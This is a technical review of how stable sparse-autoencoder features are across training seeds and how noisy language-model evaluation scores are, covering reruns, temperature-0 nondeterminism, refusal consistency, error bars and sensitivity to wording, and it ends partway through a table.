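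*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows that a shared starting point can make runs look stable. Archetypal SAEs build every feature direction as a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually the centers of clusters in the activations. Earlier work reported that they were unusually stable, but every run in those experiments started with the same decoder. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different starting decoders, the average distance (one minus the cosine) from a feature to its nearest neighbor in the other run was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues' runs started from different points, so training converged on their stable features.

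### Stability by type of SAE

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement with other types of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer, keeping the dictionary at 16,384 features. The table gives some of their results. "Active" is the average number of features active on a token, and "variance explained" is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Type of SAE | Active | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
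| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens, so one token can have more active features than another. Its results are almost identical to those of TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that most of the instability comes from having a hard limit, whether it applies to each token or to the batch. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$, which makes the dictionary more stable but less accurate.

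The ReLU SAE with 91 active features per token and the TopK SAE with 32 explain nearly the same share of the variance, yet the TopK SAE has about nine times as many unstable features. Poorer reconstruction therefore can't fully explain why ReLU SAEs are more stable. The ReLU SAE is less sparse, however, because it needs almost three times as many active features per token to reach that accuracy.

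### What the unstable features respond to

Stable features are active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable features on 0.18%. The two groups also tend to respond to different kinds of pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model explain each feature, then kept the explanations that predicted the feature's activity reasonably well. Typical unstable features respond to spelling, such as words starting with "Tor" or containing "cran", while typical stable features respond to reflexive pronouns or to phrases such as "no longer". The word "substring" appears in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable features, while "phrase" appears in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable features.

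The difference is clear enough that GPT-5, given 100 labeled examples, could sort another 100 explanations into the two classes with 88% accuracy. It received only the text of the explanations and no definition of the labels. But 11% of the stable explanations mention substrings, so a researcher can't assume that a feature is unstable just because it responds to spelling.

### The masking test

To find out how much each class matters, Gerasimov and colleagues set some features to zero and measured the damage. They removed four randomly chosen unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. This ratio more than makes up for the difference, since at the average frequencies above, four unstable features are active on a combined 0.72% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for one stable feature.

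They measured the damage by how much explained variance the SAE's reconstruction lost, and by how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token when the reduced reconstruction replaced the original activation. They repeated the sampling ten times for each number of removed features. On both measures, removing even a large number of unstable features did little harm, while removing far fewer stable features did much more.

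Removing features also shortens the reconstruction, which could hurt the model whatever the features mean. To control for this, a second version of the test rescaled each reconstruction to its original length, and the stable features still mattered more.

The test measures average damage on ordinary web text. A feature that is active only when a model is about to deceive someone would hardly affect this average, even if removing it changed the deceptive replies completely. The results therefore support ignoring unstable features when the goal is to rebuild typical activations, but they can't show that an unstable feature is irrelevant to a rare behavior.

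### More training, other models and an untrained model

Longer training removes only part of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the length of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early, then leveled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising at the end, but more and more slowly.

The share of unstable features varies widely between models and layers. With 16,384 features, 22% were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10. At layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, only 0.5% were unstable. The most extreme case is layer 7 of Pythia 160M, where the unstable share was 6% with 16,384 features, 10% with 32,768 and 47% with 65,536. At layer 4 of GPT-2, by contrast, enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9%.

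All 96 runs share a training recipe and data order, which alone might produce matching features. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed and most features became unstable, across a wide range of matching thresholds. The trained model's stable features must therefore depend on something GPT-2 learned.

Explanation scores did not show the same difference, since SAEs on the untrained model could also score highly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had already found this for Pythia models of many sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In their conference paper's abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The untrained-model control strongly supports using stability as a null check.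 It supports using it as a faithfulness filter less strongly, because a feature can recur in every run without the model's later layers using it.

### How unstable features can share a stable subspace

When a feature has no match in another run, the second SAE may have missed the pattern entirely, or it may have represented the same pattern with a different set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the latter is often the case. Their explanation relies on subspaces. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by adding multiples of some given directions. For example, two directions usually span a plane.

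Suppose run A learns three features that point along the axes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Run B learns three different ones:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2).$$

Each direction in B has length one and is at right angles to the other two. Its cosine with any of A's directions is at most 0.67, so under the usual threshold the runs share no features. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Run A rebuilds the activation $(1,1,4)$ exactly with feature activations of 1, 1 and 4, and run B does so with 3, 0 and 3.

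In this invented example, no feature recurs, although the subspace recurs perfectly. Which of the two sets of directions, or bases, the SAE learns depends on where training starts. Several theoretical papers suggest why real SAEs might also have alternative solutions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that many concepts occupy curved regions with several dimensions. An SAE can represent such a region with a compact group of features that spans it, or with many features that each cover one part. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that the standard training objective favors adding extra directions inside such a subspace, even when a basis already spans it. The general pattern is older than SAEs. *Convergent Learning* (2015) reported that separately trained neural networks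 shared low-dimensional subspaces but not the individual directions within them.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 of the features generic directions and confined the other 20 to a two-dimensional subspace. Each data point was the sum of eight features. They trained TopK SAEs on this data from several seeds. The 80 generic features recurred almost every time and closely matched the true directions. The other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, and the SAEs recovered their individual directions poorly. But the subspaces that different runs learned for these 20 features were more similar than expected by chance.

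A free choice of directions within the plane can't be the only reason the figure is as low as 0.25. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees on either side, which covers about a quarter of a circle. If each run learned 20 random directions lying exactly in the plane, nearest-neighbor matching would find a partner for more than 99% of them. Probably either most of the learned directions lie partly outside the plane, or only a few SAE features represent it. The experiment still shows that low-rank features can be hard to recover individually.

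In another test on the artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues looked for traces of the 20 true features in the SAE's errors. They selected data points on which exactly one unstable feature was active and added that feature's direction to the SAE's reconstruction error. If the rest of the reconstruction is correct, the result should lie close to one of the true features. They then clustered the results, and the cluster centers matched the true features much better than the SAE's own directions did. Information about the true features was therefore still recoverable, but the method requires knowing how many there are. Putting the recovered directions back into the SAE and retraining the encoder did not improve the reconstruction.

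### Evidence from GPT-2

In the real SAEs, this subspace is large. Gerasimov and colleagues measured its effective rank, which counts the dimensions that a set of directions occupies but gives less weight to those it barely extends into. Using sets of equal size, they found that unstable features had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (roughly 450 to 500), while stable features had about 80% (roughly 620).

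They then took the main dimensions of the unstable features in one run and measured how much of the other runs' unstable features fell within that subspace. It described them accurately, but some overlap is unavoidable with subspaces this large. Even a random subspace of 500 dimensions would contain about 65% of the squared length of a typical direction.

A further test partly avoids this problem. A simple classifier learned to identify unstable features from their directions in one SAE, and it worked almost as well on an SAE from another seed. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of features it flags that are in fact unstable, reached 0.67 to 0.73 depending on the definition of unstable. The directions of unstable features are therefore partly predictable from one run to the next.

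Gerasimov and colleagues present shared subspaces as one concrete mechanism that can produce instability, but say their evidence does not prove that every unstable feature arises this way. They also note that the exact membership of the two classes depends on the chosen thresholds.

### A dictionary built from many runs

If many features recur, researchers can collect them from several runs instead of trying to make a single run more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues went through the features of several SAEs one by one and added each to a pool unless its cosine similarity to a feature already in the pool was at least 0.7. They estimated how often each pooled feature recurred across those SAEs, built a new SAE from the 16,384 most reproducible, and trained it briefly on about two million tokens.

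The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, and its features had a higher mean reappearance probability. A version built from the least reproducible features did worse than an SAE trained from random weights for the same short time. Pooling a modest number of SAEs was enough to fill most of the dictionary with stable features, so the method doesn't require 96 runs.

Results on standard SAE tests were mixed. The average explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and the score for how well a single feature identifies a known concept rose from 0.656 to 0.673. Scores fell on two tests that remove features to change what a classifier detects, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

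During the brief training, some of the selected features drifted toward directions with lower reappearance probabilities. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can help with reconstruction. Because of this drift, a researcher should measure stability again after training a pooled dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues add that avoiding a trade-off between stability and accuracy with a pooled dictionary doesn't show that a single training run could avoid it.

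### Predicting stability from a single run

Training even ten SAEs takes a lot of compute for a large model. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict which features will recur from measurements on one SAE. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M, using three seeds for each setting. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had none, and they left out features with exactly one match. With only three seeds, this definition of "stable" is looser, because a feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.8 would still count as stable 64% of the time.

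Their classifier uses six measurements of each feature: how often it is active, its average strength when active, how much it contributes to the reconstruction, the length of its encoder row, its encoder offset, and its crowding. Crowding is the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary.

At $k = 64$ and one billion tokens, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. Activation frequency alone scored 0.610, and crowding alone scored 0.816, the highest of the six measures. Removing frequency from the full set made no difference, while removing either crowding or average strength lowered the AUROC by about 0.03.

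The weak result for frequency seems to conflict with Song and colleagues, who found that similarity rose steeply with frequency. One likely reason is that Lim and colleagues excluded features active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens (about 76 times per million). This cutoff removed the rare features on which Song and colleagues' runs agreed least, so the classifier was not tested on them.

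A classifier trained on Pythia 70M also worked on larger Pythia models, scoring 0.846 on the 160M model and 0.819 on the 410M model, within about 0.01 of classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2, it scored 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the measurements to GPT-2's range. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because the reconstruction measurement varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 and outweighed the others. The score also fell to 0.697 when a classifier trained on SAEs at 50 million tokens was tested on SAEs at one billion. The method is therefore useful for a first screening, provided the SAEs have had similar amounts of training.

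### Why crowded features recur

Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions recurred more than isolated ones. They had expected the reverse, because crowded regions seemed to leave more room for different choices of direction. Perhaps crowded regions contain important concepts, and every run devotes many features to them.

Another possible explanation is that a crowded region offers more chances to find a close direction. Lim and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the second dictionary, which preserves its crowding but destroys any real correspondence with the first. No rotated pair reached 0.7. When they labeled the closest rotated matches as stable, crowding predicted the labels no better than chance.

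They also calculated the correlation between each stable feature's activations and those of its closest match in another run. The median was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest feature. The correlation was highest among the most crowded features, at 0.95, and was 0.87 among the most isolated. Stable features therefore tend to recur with much the same activity, even where many similar directions are available.

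The same pair of SAEs can have both a correlation of 0.90 and the overlap of only 0.398 that Nelson and colleagues found between the sets of active features in two runs. The correlation covers only stable features, whereas Nelson and colleagues included every active feature. Their overlap also counts a barely active feature as much as a strongly active one, while a correlation depends mostly on strong activations.

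### Whether crowding contradicts the subspace account

Lim and colleagues use the correlation of 0.90 to argue that stable features don't merely appear to recur because the runs share a subspace. Any run would place some direction near a given feature in that subspace, but features matched only for that reason would often be active on different tokens. The matched features are usually active on the same tokens.

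Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features, which have no individual matches, still share a subspace. Lim and colleagues' result can't refute this because they did not measure activation agreement for unstable features. Stable features could recur individually while unstable features recur only as a group.

Lim and colleagues' finding on crowding is harder to reconcile with the artificial experiment. The features that fail to recur in their SAEs are the isolated ones, whereas those that fail to recur in the artificial experiment are the 20 low-rank features, which are by far the most crowded because they share two dimensions.

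The real GPT-2 subspaces don't have this problem, because unstable features can occupy a smaller subspace and still be less crowded. About 1,600 unstable features spread over roughly 500 dimensions, or about three per dimension. About 8,600 stable features share at most 768 dimensions, or at least about 11 per dimension. This calculation is rough because crowding depends on local clusters as well as overall density. It suggests that both findings can be true, but that the artificial data are a poor model of the geometry in real SAEs.

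### Whether matched features do the same thing

Two features can be active on the same tokens and still have different effects on the model, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. Li tested whether matching features have the same effect in image models. He removed a feature from one layer and measured the change in the model's final output, then did the same with the matching feature from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

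In the middle layer of the image model DINOv2, 12% of matched pairs passed. The share was 41% in a late layer of another model, SigLIP, and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2, where the SAEs had half as many features. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions. In these three settings, every pair that passed had both decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7, but some pairs above 0.7 failed. In the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of 512 such pairs failed.

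Li's test is demanding. Li's formula for the difference between two features is $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, so if the features are equally strong ($r = 1$) and their activations have a cosine of $\rho = 0.90$, the decoder cosine $c$ must be about 0.97 to bring the difference down to a quarter at that layer. For rarely active features, the activation cosine is close to the correlation that Lim and colleagues measured. Many of their stable pairs might therefore fail Li's test, although a language model could respond differently from an image model.

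Li also tried to replace each feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE. The three settings each had between 544 and 2,048 weakly matched pairs, and no more than 11 passed in any setting. We would expect this if the subspace account is right. In the three-dimensional example above, removing A's third feature subtracts $(0,0,4)$ from the activation. B's active features contribute $(2,-1,2)$ and $(-1,2,2)$, and no weighted sum of these gives $(0,0,4)$. Two runs can therefore share a subspace and still allow different edits to the model. Removing a whole group of unstable features in one run, and the corresponding group in another, would better test whether the groups are equivalent.

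### Why these figures are higher than 30%

The mean reappearance probability of 75% is the closest equivalent to the 30% of features that two SAEs shared on Llama 3 8B, because the average chance of a match is also the fraction of features expected to match in a single new run. The stable shares of 52% and 64% are less comparable to that 30%. The 52% share, for example, counts only features that recur in at least 95% of the runs, which is a stricter condition than matching in one new run.

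Part of the gap arises because Paulo and Belrose use a stricter matching rule, while the other two groups compare only decoder directions. Switching from nearest-neighbor matching to the Hungarian algorithm again makes little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues did so, the old and new sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%.

The Llama SAEs also had 131,000 features, eight times as many as those in the main GPT-2 experiment, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. But dictionary size can't explain the whole difference. Both groups trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia 160M. Gerasimov and colleagues classified 57% of the features at layer 7 as stable, which implies that at least 54% would match in a typical new run. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% matched between two runs. Because the dictionaries were the same size and the language models were nearly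 identical, this gap must come from other choices, such as the matching rule and the part of the model the activations came from.

The value of $k$ can matter even more. In Lim and colleagues' experiment on Pythia 70M, 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and only 3.4% at $k = 256$. Most features at $k = 256$ were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable.

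## What happens when the same evaluation is run again

A link between a feature and a disposition also depends on the behavioral score, which can change even when the test stays the same. The simplest way to measure this noise is to repeat the test with the same model, prompts and scoring.

### Ten runs of the same coding agents

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) repeatedly ran the same evaluation on coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which the agent must fix a reported software problem. Automated tests check whether the fix works, so there is no judge model to add noise. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times.

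The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For example, Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. The standard deviations between runs were 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Standard deviations are better than ranges for comparing studies, because ranges tend to widen as more runs are added.

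With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent can easily differ by 4 points. A developer who tests an old and a new version once each and finds a gain of 2 or 3 points may therefore have improved nothing. To detect a true difference of $\Delta$ points with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

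runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $\sigma = 1.5$, this comes to 9 runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point.

The average also doesn't show how many tasks an agent solves in some attempts but not others. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average with R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of them at least once, but only 15.5% every time. On about 37% of the tasks, then, it would succeed in at least one of the five attempts and fail in at least one.

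These scores are success rates for fixing software, and a model's tendency to flatter or deceive could vary more or less between runs. The results are most relevant to behavioral tests in which a model also acts over many steps, because an early difference has more chances to change later steps.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make scores repeatable in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment. For all six pairings of model and scaffold, the standard deviation at temperature 0 was at least as large as at the normal setting, though ten runs are too few to show that temperature 0 makes the scores noisier.

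The underlying cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller.

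The reason the order would change between runs is less obvious. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects the common explanation that it changes because a graphics processor divides the work among many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave identical results every time, and the operations a language model uses to produce text don't normally add numbers in the order the cores finish.

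According to Thinking Machines, the main cause is the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times, and users cannot see or control how busy the server is. Software that adds in the same order at every batch size would remove this source of variation, but it can be slower.

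A long reply gives such a small difference many chances to swap two nearly tied tokens. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' examples, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search", searched a single file, and put its change in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

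Temperature 0 can also change the behavior under test. With the simpler of the two scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

### Refusals across five seeds

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied the tendency of models to refuse harmful requests. He gave 876 such requests to four fairly small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

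Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 replies. This figure makes the models look more erratic than they are, because one unusual reply out of 20 is enough for a request to be counted. If a model gives an unusual reply to some request 5% of the time, that request has a 64% chance of receiving more than one label in 20 tries, but only 23% in five. The figure also mixes replies from different temperatures, although most tests use only one.

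Comparing runs at the same temperature is more useful. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen calculated how often the label from a single run matched the most common label among the five seeds.

| Runs used | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

These percentages are too favorable because the verdict includes the run being tested. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time and complies the other half. A single run is independent of five new runs, so it should match their verdict only 50% of the time. But if the run is one of the five, it matches the verdict 69% of the time, because its own result counts toward that verdict.

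The same figures give an approximate rate of agreement between two separate runs. When one of five replies has a different label, a randomly chosen reply disagrees with the verdict 20% of the time, but four of the ten possible pairs of replies disagree, which is 40%, or twice the single-reply rate. For other splits of the labels, the pair rate is 1.33 to 1.75 times the single-reply rate. At temperature 1, single runs disagree with the verdict on 9.7% of requests, so two runs must disagree with each other on between 13% and 19%.

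At temperature 0, the labels were much more stable than the text. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same reply in all five runs for 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. The labels differed between runs for only 5.1% of the requests with Llama and 9.2% with Qwen, so most changes in wording evidently did not change whether the model refused. This may be why temperature 0 helped here and not with the coding agents, whose later steps depend on the exact text of earlier ones.

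Some of these label changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, and the judge labeled the replies inconsistently for nine of those requests. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, so the scoring in this part of the experiment was not fully deterministic. The agreement figures in the table come from a different judge, which ran at temperature 0.

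Across runs of the test, replies to requests for copyrighted text varied by far the most, while replies about self-harm hardly varied. A model's refusals vary most when its chance of refusing is near one half, so a test of borderline requests is noisier than a test of obviously dangerous ones.

### Why a total score can be steadier than its parts

*Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on six Arabic-language models, gives very different results. The developers ran each model three times on each benchmark, changing only the sampling seed. Almost 90% of the results had a standard deviation of less than one point over the three runs. The safety scores were among the steadiest, with standard deviations of at most 0.63 points.

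The number of questions explains much of the difference. If a model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, the variance of its score between runs on the same $N$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{N}\times\text{the average of } p_i(1 - p_i).$$

The average variance per question is zero if the model always answers each question the same way, and 0.25 if every answer is a coin toss. For the coding agents, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies an average of about 0.11. The least stable benchmark in *Jais 3* has 100 questions about long documents and a typical standard deviation of 3.1 points, which implies an average of about 0.10. The answers were about equally variable in the two tests, but the smaller test had a noisier score because it had fewer questions. At the other extreme, the score on ArabicMMLU, which originally had 14,455 questions, varied by only about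 0.2 points.

The same formula reconciles Larsen's results with those of *Jais 3*. If two runs at temperature 1 disagree on 19% of requests, the average of $p_i(1 - p_i)$ is half of that, or 0.097. Over 876 requests, this gives the refusal rate a standard deviation of about 1 point, because most of the changes cancel out. A tester needs several runs to find out whether a model will refuse a particular request, but one run may be enough to estimate how often it refuses overall.

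Reliability also depends on how much the models differ, so a score with a standard deviation below one point can still be unreliable. The six Jais models have nearly the same refusal scores on AraSafe, an Arabic safety test, with means between 92.2% and 93.3%. After removing the noise from the spread of these means, the true differences have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. This is roughly the same as the noise in a single run, so the reliability of a single run is only about 0.5. This estimate is very rough because it comes from six models and three runs, but reliability is much higher on ArabicMMLU, above 0.99, where the same models score between 70% and 89%.

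### How many responses a reliable score needs

The effect of sampling can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose a group of models show some behavior in 30% of their responses on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A tester collects $n$ responses from each model, each to a different randomly chosen prompt, and scores the model by the share that show the behavior.

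A single yes-or-no response from a randomly chosen model has a variance of $0.30 \times 0.70 = 0.21$. Of this, $0.10^2 = 0.01$ comes from real differences between the models, which leaves 0.20 for chance. Averaging $n$ responses divides the chance part by $n$, so

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.20/n} = \frac{n}{n + 20}.$$

| Responses per model | Standard deviation of the error | Reliability |
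| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.141 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.063 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 0.020 | 0.96 |

With 10 responses, the error is larger than the differences the tester wants to measure. If two models have true rates of 0.30 and 0.40, the model with the lower rate gets the higher score 24% of the time, and the two tie another 17% of the time. With 500 responses, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order is below one in a thousand.

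The number of responses required depends heavily on the models and the behavior. If the models are fine-tuned versions of a single model and their true rates have a standard deviation of only 0.03, even 500 responses give a reliability of 0.68. Rare behaviors also require many responses, because the models' true rates tend to be close together. If the average rate is 2% and the standard deviation is 1 point, 10 responses give a reliability of 0.05, and reaching 0.90 takes more than 1,700. A study of deception could easily have this problem, because most models rarely deceive users in ordinary conversations.

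### Error bars when prompts repeat

Testers often collect several replies to each prompt. Replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so ten replies to one prompt contain less information than one reply to each of ten prompts. An error bar calculated as if all the replies were independent will be too short.

*GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, recommends a correction from survey research called the design effect. It is the factor by which repetition increases the variance of the average, compared with the same number of independent replies:

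$$1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1).$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of replies per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. In the earlier example of a model that flatters with probability 0.9 on half of all prompts and 0.1 on the rest, $\rho$ is $0.16/0.25 = 0.64$. With ten replies to each of 100 prompts, the design effect is 6.76. The correct standard error is 0.041, which is 2.6 times the 0.016 we would get by treating the 1,000 replies as independent.

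A statistical shortcut is to average the scores of the replies to each prompt, then calculate the standard error from those averages. *GYROval* takes this advice from a 2024 paper by Evan Miller on error bars for evaluations. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, cites the same paper for the finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. When *evalci* reanalyzed a public comparison of many models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

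Comparing models question by question shortens the error bars because it cancels much of the variation in question difficulty. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, and the tester uses one answer per problem and ignores the pairing, their scores must differ by 11 points for the result to be significant. Pairing the answers reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

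Wang found that in such paired comparisons, different answers to the same question usually add more noise than the choice of questions. Repeated sampling is therefore often worthwhile for telling two models apart. But a study that correlates scores with features across many models also needs enough models. *GYROval* warns that standard corrections for clustered data underestimate the error with fewer than about 50 clusters. When each model is one cluster and a study has only 11 to 20 models, a test with an intended false positive rate of 5% can have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

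More elaborate methods estimate several kinds of noise at once. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use mixed models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full version of the NIST guidance. These models estimate the difficulty of each question along with the separate sources of variance. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) resamples the results of tests in several languages and tasks. It concludes that differences between tasks can be the largest source of uncertainty in an overall score, and that a leaderboard that ignores them will look more precise than it is.

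### What more sampling cannot remove

Rerunning a test shows only the noise that changes from one run to the next. The coding agent DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of 500 tasks with R2E-Gym. If that score is used to estimate its success rate on similar tasks, the standard error is about $\sqrt{0.344 \times 0.656/500}$, or 2.1 points. The standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, which accounts for about half of the variance. The rest comes from the choice of tasks and would remain after any number of reruns.

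With few prompts, reruns can be seriously misleading. Take the group of models with an average rate of 0.30 again, and suppose that half of the chance variance of 0.20 arises because different prompts trigger the behavior in different models. The other half comes from varying replies to the same prompt. A tester who collects 500 responses from each model by asking 10 prompts 50 times gets an error variance of

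$$\frac{0.10}{10} + \frac{0.10}{500} = 0.0102.$$

The reliability is then about 0.50, compared with 0.96 for 500 different prompts. But if the tester checks the scores by rerunning the same 10 prompts, the two sets of scores will have a correlation of 0.99. Each model's luck with those prompts is the same in both runs, so it looks like a real difference between models. Errors due to the wording of the instructions, the choice of judge or the fine-tuning run can go unnoticed in the same way.

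## How scores change with wording, judge and fine-tuning run

A tester can find errors that come from wording by giving the same models a second version of the test. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, did this with three questionnaires that psychologists had written for people, on sexism, racism and morality. They tested 17 models with five random seeds each. They rephrased every statement without changing its meaning, reversed the order of the answer options, and replaced the colon in "Your answer:" with a question mark. For each change, they calculated the share of answers that stayed the same.

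Even a careful paraphrase can slightly change a statement's meaning, so Jung and colleagues compared the models' consistency with that of 150 people in the United States who answered both versions. Most models were within the human range on all three tests, but two small ones, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, fell below it on the racism test with every seed. The new punctuation left at least 75% of answers unchanged in most models.

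Reversing the options had a much larger effect, even though each number kept its label. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism statements, and Llama 3.1 8B to 28% of the racism statements. A model choosing at random from five options would repeat its answer 20% of the time.

These percentages can't be read as reliabilities, because a changed answer may move a score by one point or by four, and a new wording that moves every model's score equally doesn't change their ranking. Also, some answers would have changed even without an edit, because the models ran at their default temperatures.

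Tests of moral judgment can be just as sensitive to wording. Lin describes a study by Oh and Demberg (2025) in which relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent moral preferences. Rephrasing the instruction to answer in one word as a polite question also changed some judgments. Lin also cites experiments in which format changes moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, though typical changes were smaller.

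Jung and colleagues summarize earlier studies of other psychological questionnaires, which had mixed results. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2024) and Shu and colleagues (2024) found that models answered personality questionnaires differently after small changes to the prompt. Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023) reworded an anxiety questionnaire and shuffled its options, and found acceptable reliability in 6 of 12 models. Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models, but they added descriptions of invented people to the prompts, so the result may depend on the people described.

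### Averaging over wordings

The effect of a wording on a ranking depends on how much it differs between models. Take the earlier group of models whose true rates average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose the tester puts the same instruction before every question, and this instruction raises some models' rates and lowers others', with a standard deviation of 0.08. With one wording, reliability cannot exceed

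$$\frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2 + 0.08^2} = 0.61,$$

however many responses the tester collects. With ten independent wordings, the variance from wording falls to a tenth and the limit rises to 0.94.

For $n$ responses spread evenly over $V$ wordings,

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.0064/V + 0.1936/n}.$$

The 0.1936 is what remains of the 0.20 that the earlier calculation treated as chance, after subtracting the part due to wording.

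| Wordings | 100 responses | 500 responses | Unlimited responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
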